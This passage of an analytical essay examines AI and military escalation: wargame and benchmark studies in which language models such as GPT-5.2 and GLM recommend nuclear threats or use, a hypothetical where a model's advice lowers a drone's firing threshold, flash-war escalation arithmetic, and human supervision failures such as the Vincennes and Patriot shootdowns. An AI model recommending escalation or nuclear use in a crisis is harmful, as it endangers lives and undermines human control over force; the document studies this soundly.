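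The totals also include accidents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war. In both cases counted as such, it had picked a lower option, and the simulation raised it to the top. The post criticises Payne for writing in one passage that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far, although the paper explains the accidents elsewhere. The share of games in which a model chose to use a nuclear weapon was lower than 95 per cent, but probably still well over half.

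### The same questions, five times each

The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), tests models on single decisions rather than long games. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops AI for the US military. Two specialists in international security wrote the 151 published scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The others concern arms control, whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, and how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme.

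The researchers put different countries into each scenario and added sentences that changed its framing, which gave 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

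The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached 450 or higher in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but almost never recommended a nuclear attack in the benchmark. Part of the gap arises because a longer game gives the model more chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each of 15 turns would do so in about 26 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26). The rest presumably comes from the stakes, the rules and the way a conflict builds up over many turns, so a rate of nuclear use is meaningful only for the game in which it was measured.

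All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 84.5 per cent of the time would reach only that figure, because 0.845⁵ is about 0.43. But if every prompt were that stable, at least four of the five runs would agree on 83 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. Some combinations of model and scenario must therefore be much less stable than others. An officer who asks a question only once can't tell whether the model's answer to it is stable.

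For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same recommendation in all five runs for 72 per cent of prompts. It also had the highest rates of recommending no escalation and of recommending nuclear use.

### Who is asking, and how

The benchmark's scenarios mention no existing alliances, so Jensen and colleagues could give different countries the same problem. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Seven of the eight models recommended them most often for North Korea, while Claude recommended them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

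These differences may reflect real policy rather than prejudice. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and good advice might take that into account. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model could also be repeating a country's reputation. The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations, so the researchers do not call the differences bias. Whatever the cause, the border army should not rely on a test in which the same model advised the United States.

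Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added two sentences to one version of each scenario, the first stating that the country's survival was in danger and the second raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

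A list of five options may leave out what a model would otherwise advise. To check this, the researchers randomly selected a tenth of the scenarios, took one prompt from each, and added the option "None of the above", with space for an alternative. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. The two specialists who had written the scenarios then compared each alternative with the original options, without seeing each other's judgments.

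For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one of the two readers thought the closest option on the list was the model's usual choice, but both thought so for only 20. Most alternatives combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve. Of the 12 that neither reader matched to the model's usual choice, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The list does not seem to have created the general pattern, but it did remove conditions, and a condition such as "unless they withdraw by noon", attached to advice to shell the guns, can matter a great deal in a crisis.

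Jensen and colleagues defend the list by arguing that military planners also present leaders with a few prepared courses of action. The comparison is fair, but only partly, because a model in the benchmark's main test could not ask for better options as a leader can.

### Games that reward escalation

The rules of the simulation are a bigger problem for Payne's results. A side that showed restraint while its opponent escalated lost territory, and territory decided the winner. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI* argues that the models were just following the rules of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

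The absence of concessions in particular is weaker evidence about the models than it first seems. Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by agreeing to remove his missiles, which left both countries better off. Payne's game would have treated this as a withdrawal that lost him ground, and it had no way to record the benefit to both sides.

Payne replies to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting cued the models' behavior. The three models received the same briefings but behaved very differently, and each behaved much the same whichever country it led. This shows that the game did not determine the results, though the models might still escalate less in a game where a settlement counted as success.

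Other researchers have found less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players avoided war for several turns and went no further than nuclear demonstrations, which surprised League and Dawson given the earlier studies. This was before they raised the stakes by giving one country new tactical nuclear weapons. The cause of AI escalation still seems to be unknown and worth investigating.

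In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay also considers abstract games a limited guide to real escalation. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames with human players, then ran detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use occurred mostly when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it usually stayed limited. Stalemates were more common than victories.

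Keay regards similar conclusions from exercises with human players as support for these results, but the model had been given insights from such exercises, which weakens that support. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used GPT-5.1 in a similar way, running each scenario 100 times while randomly varying assumptions such as how united the allies were. These runs give a good picture of how the model's answers vary with those assumptions, but they can't show how likely a nuclear war would be in the real world, because every run relies on the same model and briefing.

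### What people would have done

Of the main experiments, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues had people play the same game as the models. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in the tournament remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares a game with real life. Human players, who know that nobody will die, might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think Payne's work is thoughtful and more careful than most of the headlines about it. They object to sweeping readings of it, including the claim that the tournament proves AI will create dangerous new paths to escalation. According to the blog post *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), they also object that a simulated crisis between two models lacks the main value of a wargame, which is to reveal how people think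 under pressure.

That is a good argument against using models to predict what governments will do, but a weaker one against using the games to test the models themselves. An army that plans to ask a model for advice in a crisis needs to know what the model tends to recommend, even if a general would recommend something different.

Jensen and colleagues also lack a human comparison. They explain that experts disagree so strongly that they would have needed answers from a wide range of people, which they recommend for future work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) supports their point, describing an extraordinary level of uncertainty in escalation forecasts that came largely from deep disagreements about how escalation works. There may therefore be no single human standard for judging whether a model is too aggressive. It would still be useful to know whether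 five experts, or one expert asked five times, would agree more often than the models did.

### Newer models and attempts at restraint

The models in the 2024 studies are long out of date, and even Payne's tournament used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released months before the two rival models came out. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Payne accepts, as do Jensen and colleagues, that the findings apply only to the versions tested.

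Newer models have not been consistently more restrained in the tests so far. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in the simulation with invented countries. But in the Taiwan game, the newer GPT-4o tended to choose more aggressive actions than the experts when it simulated longer discussions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer models in the benchmark, recommended nuclear use most often, though very rarely.

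Nobody seems to have shown a reliable way to make a model's crisis advice less escalatory. A developer's ordinary training probably helps, since the version of GPT-4 without it was by far the most violent model that Rivera and colleagues tested. But that version was also worse at following instructions, so some of its violence may have come from confusion. Payne suspects that similar training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. If so, the training did not keep GPT-5.2 restrained when defeat was close, although the model still did not choose all-out nuclear war.

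Telling a model the government's aims may not make it more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without a list of the president's priorities, which put the lives of American troops first, the safety of the ships second and avoiding an escalating crisis third. With the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often recommended holding fire unless fired upon, and GPT-3.5 more often recommended firing on the Chinese boats. The models may have been sensibly following the order of the list. The border government could get the same result if it told a model to protect its soldiers and avoid a wider war, in that order.

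Even a plain fact in the briefing can affect the model unexpectedly. Telling it that talks open on Thursday might make it more patient. But if the talks are likely to freeze the border where it stands that morning, Thursday is the kind of deadline that preceded GPT-5.2's most extreme moves. The army would have to test the briefing with and without the sentence about the talks.

Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Basing a safeguard on this effect without knowing why it happens would be odd. A simpler precaution is to ask the same question many times, in different words, and show officers the whole range of answers. This would keep them from mistaking one unusual answer for the model's typical answer, though it would not make the advice more restrained.

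### From advice to a weapon

The models in these experiments were given a few paragraphs about a crisis and chose among courses of action for a government. None of the experiments tested a weapon. The models had no camera, classifier or firing threshold, and they did not have to decide within seconds whether a particular truck was hostile. An image classifier like the one on the border drone is not trained on the writings of strategists such as Kahn and Schelling, so a language model's habits do not necessarily carry over to it.

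Language models are more likely to affect a weapon through the people who configure it than by controlling it directly. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The Taiwan game comes closest to an engagement decision because its models recommended rules of engagement for an AI-enabled weapon before anyone used it. A preference for automated targeting at that stage would affect every later shot.

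Suppose that officers at the border ask a model to draft settings for the next drone patrol after the shelling. They start from the crisis penalties of 50 for a wrong attack and 4 for sparing a hostile truck, which put the firing threshold at about 0.93. The model advises that letting another gun truck escape would invite further attacks, so the officers raise the penalty for sparing a hostile truck to 50, and the threshold falls to 0.50. That night the drone fires at a truck with a 0.60 probability of being hostile, which it would have spared under the old settings.

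The model in this example never selected a target, and no rule about human control over individual shots would have applied to its advice. To find the cause of the attack, an investigator would need a record of the officers' questions, the model's answers and the changes the officers made as a result. The investigator would also have to put the same question to the model several times, because it might give the answer that lowered the threshold only once in five attempts.

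## How fast exchanges and misread signals widen a clash

In the border drone example so far, the truck's crew, the neighbour's gunners and the officers deciding how to answer the shelling were all people who could hesitate. Suppose instead that the neighbour installs an automatic battery that locates any weapon firing across the line and fires back. The border government then sends up drones set to attack any battery that shells its territory. Most armies would call each rule self-defence. But under the two rules together, each shot triggers another, and the exchange can continue without a decision by either government.

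### Sensible replies that grow

Such an exchange can grow even if neither army is aggressive. If a weapon destroys its target two times out of three, it takes 1.5 weapons on average to destroy one launcher, so an army that tries to destroy all ten launchers that just fired at it will use about 15 weapons.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what can follow, but it is not a forecast. The border government fires first. The neighbour answers every attack with s times as many weapons, and the border government answers every reply with r times as many. After one reply from each side, the exchange is r × s times as large as before, so it grows if r × s > 1 and dies down if r × s < 1.

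If each side fires an average of 1.5 weapons in reply to each one the other fires, the first weapon brings an average of 1.5 in reply, then 2.25, then about 3.4. The ninth reaction is 1.5⁹, or about 38 weapons, and by then the two sides have fired about 113. The nine reactions take 18 seconds at two seconds each, or 45 minutes if officers spend five minutes on each. In the slower exchange, a minister who hears about the first shot ten minutes later can still step in when the two sides have fired about five weapons. In the faster one, all nine reactions are over more than nine minutes before the minister hears about the first shot.

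Restraint by one side may not be enough. If the border government always fires back 0.8 times as many weapons as it received, while the neighbour stays at 1.5, then r × s is 1.2 and the exchange still grows.

| Rule | Weapons in ninth reaction | Total fired by then | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides answer at 1.5 | 38 | 113 | Keeps growing |
| Border government at 0.8, neighbour at 1.5 | 3 | 19 | Keeps growing slowly |
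| Border government at 0.6, neighbour at 1.5 | 1 | 10 | Dies out after about 25 in total |
| Both at 1.5, but no reply larger than 5 | 5 | 38 | Continues at 5 per reply |
| Both at 1.5, but each side may fire only 10 in all | 0 | 20 | Already over |

Capping the number of weapons in each reply keeps the exchange from growing but doesn't end it. If each reaction takes two seconds, the two sides would still fire 150 weapons a minute. A cap on the total number of weapons fired does end the exchange. In the model, only one side needs this cap, because once it stops firing, the other side has nothing left to answer. The side with the cap has to accept that the last attack goes unanswered until a person decides what to do.

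One side can give leaders more time by delaying its own replies, even if the other side does not and the number of weapons stays the same. If the border government takes five minutes over each of its four replies and the neighbour takes two seconds over each of its five, the nine reactions last just over 20 minutes.

Even two armies that want to reply in equal measure can escalate if they miscount. Suppose that decoys and debris make each side's sensors register 12 incoming weapons for every 10 real ones. Each side then fires 12 weapons for every 10 fired at it, believing that it is only matching the attack, and the exchange grows fivefold in nine reactions.

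### Flash crashes and flash wars

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the American defence analyst Paul Scharre worry that combat could become faster than people can follow. Chinese scholars have called this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans speak of "hyperwar". The minor mistakes and accidents that happen in every military operation might then grow into a catastrophe before anybody could intervene. Scharre had made the argument earlier in a part of his book *Army of None* (2018) titled "Flash War".

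The usual comparison is with the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. *Preventing a flash war*, a post from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes how it happened. Somebody began selling a very large number of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price later. Trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other as the price fell. Selling before the price drops further is a sensible rule for one program, but it pushes the price down for all the others. People worsened the fall by selling too.

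According to the post, the market fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes, although it had already been falling earlier that day. The post describes high-frequency trading programs as the main drivers but the definitive cause as elusive. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen between armies.

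Stock exchanges deal with the problem by halting trade. The New York Stock Exchange introduced market-wide halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added halts for individual shares after 2010. A halt works because it stops everyone at once. The programs have no new prices to react to, and people can check whether real news explains the fall. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market was enough to stop the fall there.

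No institution can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading. An exchange handles every trade and can refuse to process the next one, and after the flash crash exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off either side's drones. If one army halts on its own, the other may use the pause to attack.

A post from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build circuit breakers into all military AI. Software would score escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the score rose too fast, offensive operations on all sides would pause or shrink, while surveillance continued. The post admits that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the limit. A more basic difficulty is that each side would have to trust that the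 other's weapons contained the breaker, and both would have to calculate the same score from different and incomplete information during a battle.

A country could still limit its own weapons, since a cap on one side is enough to stop the exchange in the model. But an army that expects to lose if it waits for its officers to decide will be tempted to take them out of the process, even if it would rather keep them. CNAS quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines decided faster, "even if they're bad".

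### Why a real exchange may be slower

Sell orders cost almost nothing and travel in a fraction of a second, but weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to reach a battery 20 kilometres away, and a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. Software may choose a reply in two seconds, but unless the other side's battery reacts to the launch, it can't respond until the weapon hits.

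The model also leaves out several limits on an exchange. Armies run out of weapons. If the border government and its neighbour have 30 each and both answer every attack with 1.5 times as many weapons, the border government can't fire a full salvo at the eighth reaction, and the neighbour has almost nothing left for the ninth. Fuel and range matter too, because a drone that has circled for an hour may not have enough power left to reach a new target. Successful attacks also slow the exchange, since a destroyed launcher can't fire again.

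These brakes are weakest where forces are close together, such as warships shadowing each other in a narrow strait or two groups of drones over the same strip of land. They hardly apply to actions that involve no projectile. A radar can lock on to an aircraft, a jammer can switch on and a headquarters can raise its alert level within seconds, and each can trigger a response from the other side's software. A fast exchange might therefore consist mostly of signals and alerts, with few shots, until one system classifies the other's preparations as an attack.

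Flight time also helps leaders only if they can still recall the weapon, which jamming may prevent.

No two autonomous forces are known to have drawn each other into a larger battle, and most drones in service still depend on an operator to attack. A war that starts from nothing in 18 seconds therefore seems unlikely in the near future. An exchange seems more likely to widen over half an hour, while ministers are still trying to find out who fired first.

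Fear of a fast attack can also make a crisis more dangerous before anyone fires. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary on confrontations between the United States and Russia, defence researcher Burgess Laird writes that a government expecting a sudden attack by fast machines may want to strike first, because it doubts it would have much left to strike with afterwards. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think may plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or give commanders permission in advance. Slow missiles and small stockpiles don't prevent this if leaders believe the enemy is fast.

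### Order or error

After the drone kills four soldiers, the neighbour's ministers have to decide what the attack meant. They can see the burnt truck and perhaps the wreckage of a missile, but they can't tell from either whether anybody gave an order.

They will probably judge by the situation. Suppose that in quiet times the border government would order such an attack on one day in 10,000, and its drones would carry one out by mistake on ten days in 10,000. The probability that an attack is deliberate is then 1/11, or 9 per cent. In a crisis, the government might order an attack on 200 days in 10,000, and with more drones in the air, mistakes might happen on 20. The probability rises to 200/220, or 91 per cent, even though the drones make twice as many mistakes. These figures are invented, but they show why the same malfunction can be taken for an accident in quiet times and an act of war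 in a crisis. Ministers who assume during a crisis that an attack was ordered are reasoning correctly, but in this example they would still be wrong one time in 11.

Experience fits this reasoning. The Forge describes how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. All 290 people on board died. Washington insisted it was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. Kennedy's advisers made the same kind of mistake about the U-2 in 1962, and so did most of the models in Payne's games when the simulation turned an opponent's move into a larger one.

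A government that blames its software after an attack will do little to convince the other side, because it would have a reason to say the same thing if it had ordered the attack. The explanation would be more convincing if the government also took a step that weakened its own military position, such as grounding all its drones on that front or handing over the drone's records. But a drone that flew without a radio link may have sent back no records.

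Autonomous weapons can also make it harder for a state to judge whether an attack was deliberate. Drones running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same night, and six attacks along 40 kilometres of border look more deliberate than a single stray shot.

The other difficulty is drift from intent. To tell the truth about the gun truck, the border government would have to say that it had not wanted the attack but that the drone had worked as designed. The neighbour might find that harder to believe than a simple lie about a broken sensor.

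Autonomous weapons can also misread people, and Laird expects them to be poor at recognising restraint. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, software built to exploit every tactical opportunity may treat the lull as a chance to advance. It may also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. This would undermine one of the more hopeful features of the simple model, where a side that stops firing ends the exchange. If the other side's software attacks harder when it meets less fire, stopping could make the clash worse, and leaders would learn not to hold back.

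### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report on conventional crises by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame that gives some support to these worries. Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, since a commander who hands control to a machine gives up some of the power to back down. The signal works only if the opponent notices it. An opponent can't see a change in a ship's software settings the way it can see the ship leave port, so it may have to rely on the other side's claim that the settings have changed.

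The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk has more reason to respond to an attack on them. Yet replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally's security. The researchers also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate.

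RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. A single game can show that fast systems might cause unintended escalation, but it cannot show how often this would happen or how the same crisis would unfold with slower forces. The players also knew the exercise was about machines, which may have encouraged them to experiment with the settings. League and Dawson ask for repeated, controlled wargames to get beyond such anecdotes.

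### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) used a controlled comparison and reached a more reassuring result. The paper begins with two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

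Lin-Greenberg designed a game that varied only the aircraft, to isolate its effect. In the game, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams that each had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three learned that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

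All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, the chance of a random draw putting all three in the crewed group would be 1 in 35.

The players' discussions help to explain the split. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to prevent another attack, and worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Their responses included a diplomatic protest, a show of force and fighter escorts for later flights. Among the teams that had lost a crew, one army colonel announced that "the gloves are off", and two teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit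 the damage, for example by choosing targets where few people were likely to die.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, giving them a similar story and asking them to choose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. The difference remained when the pilot of the crewed aircraft was rescued, so deaths alone don't explain it.

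This is the best experimental evidence available on the question, but it covers a narrow case. The drones were unarmed and flown by pilots on the ground, and nobody played Katunia, so the game ended before any counter-reply. Most importantly, the drone in the game was the target, while the drone at the border killed four of the neighbour's soldiers. That puts the neighbour closer to the teams that had lost a crew. The experiment suggests that the border government would have reacted mildly if the truck had shot down its drone, but it gives no reason to expect a mild reaction from a country whose people a drone has killed.

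A milder response to losing drones may also encourage others to shoot at them. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. The Forge makes the same argument from real incidents, including one in 2023 when a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The Russian crew might have been more careful around a crewed aircraft. Using a drone may make a first shot more likely and still make the reply to it smaller. After Iran shot down the American drone in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been aboard, and the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of the strike he had cancelled.

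### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also deter an opponent from acting. Schelling compared some crises to a game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the driver who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A government could try the same by giving a computer the power to carry out its threat.

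Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when an AI system would carry it out automatically. In September 2023 they asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In a revised version, he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. About half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

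Making the threat explicit raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line from 35 to 56 per cent, and reduced support for crossing it from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent).

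The 12-point figure may be close to the upper limit of the effect, because the description stressed that a computer, not Putin, would have the last word, and a real system might well include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024, and used the milder wording again with 117 members of the British Parliament that October. All three studies gave some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent.

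The public thought that automation made an accidental nuclear launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. If leaders share the members' view, it could be dangerous in a crisis, because politicians who underestimate the risk of a malfunction are more likely to mistake one for a deliberate act.

In the surveys, participants knew that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its opponent that it was, and the opponent's intelligence services might disagree about it. Leaders also dislike giving up choices about nuclear war, so a leader might see the advantage of an automatic threat and still not dare to switch it on.

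The result probably matters less for conventional weapons. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because people doubt that a leader would choose to carry it out. But everyone already expects an army to shoot back at a gun truck, so automating that reply adds little to the threat. It also removes the option of letting the matter drop, which the government would have wanted at the border.

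### When autonomy might calm a crisis

The effect of autonomous weapons on a crisis depends heavily on what they hit. If machines mostly destroy other machines, each side has less to avenge, and both r and s may fall well below 1. Two navies could lose a few uncrewed boats in a disputed strait without escalating further. But one attack that kills a crew can raise the next reply to the level that Lin-Greenberg saw in the teams that had lost people.

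The number of serious escalations also depends on how many clashes there are. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues are more pessimistic, and expect governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers to start more small conflicts with well-matched rivals, some of which will grow. The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose two countries have ten clashes a year and 5 per cent of them escalate, an average of 0.5 serious escalations a year. If drones cut the risk to 2 per cent but triple the number of clashes, the average rises to 0.6. If the number of clashes only doubles, it falls to 0.4.

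Autonomy is more likely to help when a government uses it to wait. A drone can stay near a hostile truck and send back pictures without firing, and if the crew shoots it down, the government has lost only a machine and can take its time to respond. Autonomy is more likely to do harm when weapons on both sides react to each other automatically, at close range, with people among the targets and no way to call the weapons back.

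## What human supervisors catch and what they miss

Governments often try to reassure people about fast weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. At the border, the supervisor could be an officer who watches the drone's video and can press a button to stop it from firing. The drone had identified the gun truck correctly, so an officer who checked only the identification would have let it fire. But an officer who knew that ministers would rather lose the drone than have it fire would have pressed the button and saved the four soldiers.

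### What a supervisor needs

A supervising officer needs enough time to look, think and act before the weapon fires. Five seconds might be enough to recognise a school bus, but not to find out whether diplomatic talks are about to start.

The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. If the screen shows only a box around the truck and a score of 0.95, the officer has nothing to check the score against. A second camera, a call to a patrol on the ground or a note about Thursday's talks would help, because each could provide correct information when the classifier is wrong.

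Understanding how the system fails helps supervisors catch its errors. An officer who knows that engineers calibrated the border drone's score on the front line will be suspicious of a score of 0.95 on a quiet border, where the true probability might be 16 per cent.

The officer must have the authority to refuse an attack and a working link to the drone. Refusing must also be safe for the officer personally. If officers faced an inquiry whenever a truck they had spared was later used to kill someone, while nobody examined approved attacks that turned out badly, most people in that job would soon learn to approve.

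### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system falsely alerted Stanislav Petrov to five American intercontinental missiles. *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026) describes how Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

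Petrov had only minutes, but he was an engineer and knew that the system was new and unreliable. Soviet ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, showed no missiles, though real ones might not have come over the horizon yet. His best evidence was strategic, because he couldn't see what an American government could hope to achieve with five missiles. Software that matches flashes of light to stored patterns can't assess whether an attack makes strategic sense.

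After he refused to report an attack, his superiors reprimanded him, officially for failing to keep his log during the alarm. He said he was never certain that he was right, and another officer seeing the same screen might have reported an attack. That report alone would not have started a war, since more senior people would also have had to believe it. The case is good evidence that a supervisor can catch such an error, but little evidence of how often one would.

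### The airliner and the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship fired at it seven minutes after takeoff. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the data the ship had recorded. According to the data, the plane was climbing in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Several of the crew remembered it descending towards them, and one had reported a military code linked to Iran's F-14 fighters.

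The inquiry put much of this down to stress. Once somebody had called the plane an F-14, people took later information as confirmation. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large displays did not show whether a plane was climbing, so someone had to read its altitude from a small screen and compare successive numbers. One officer warned that the plane might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

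The captain of the *Vincennes* also had reason to fear holding fire. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles after the crew failed to defend the ship. Thirty-seven sailors died. The navy removed the *Stark*'s captain from command but did not discipline the captain of the *Vincennes*.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from software. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The navy's inquiry supports a weaker claim, that Aegis recorded the altitude and the code correctly but the crew had to work out what kind of plane it was.

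### The Patriot batteries

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including a habit of relying on the weapon's automatic settings.

Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met the very broad criteria for such missiles. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for the crew to check what else was flying nearby.

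The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for it to change course.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack, even a system that very rarely misclassified aircraft was likely to hit a friendly plane eventually. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

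The *Vincennes* crew should have put more trust in what their equipment recorded, and the Patriot crew should have put less, so telling supervisors to trust or distrust machines would not have prevented both mistakes.

| Condition | Petrov | *Vincennes* | Patriot and Tornado |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Minutes | Under four minutes | About a minute |
| Independent information | Ground radars, his own reasoning | Available, but hard to read | Very little |
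| Understanding of the system | Good | Mixed | Poor, because training stressed trust |
| Authority to refuse | Could report a false alarm | Captain could hold fire | Crew could hold fire |
| Danger if a refusal was wrong | Less warning of a nuclear attack | Loss of the ship | Loss of the battery |

Everyone listed in the table had the authority to refuse. A policy that guarantees a human decision gives supervisors that authority, but not necessarily the time, information or training to use it well.

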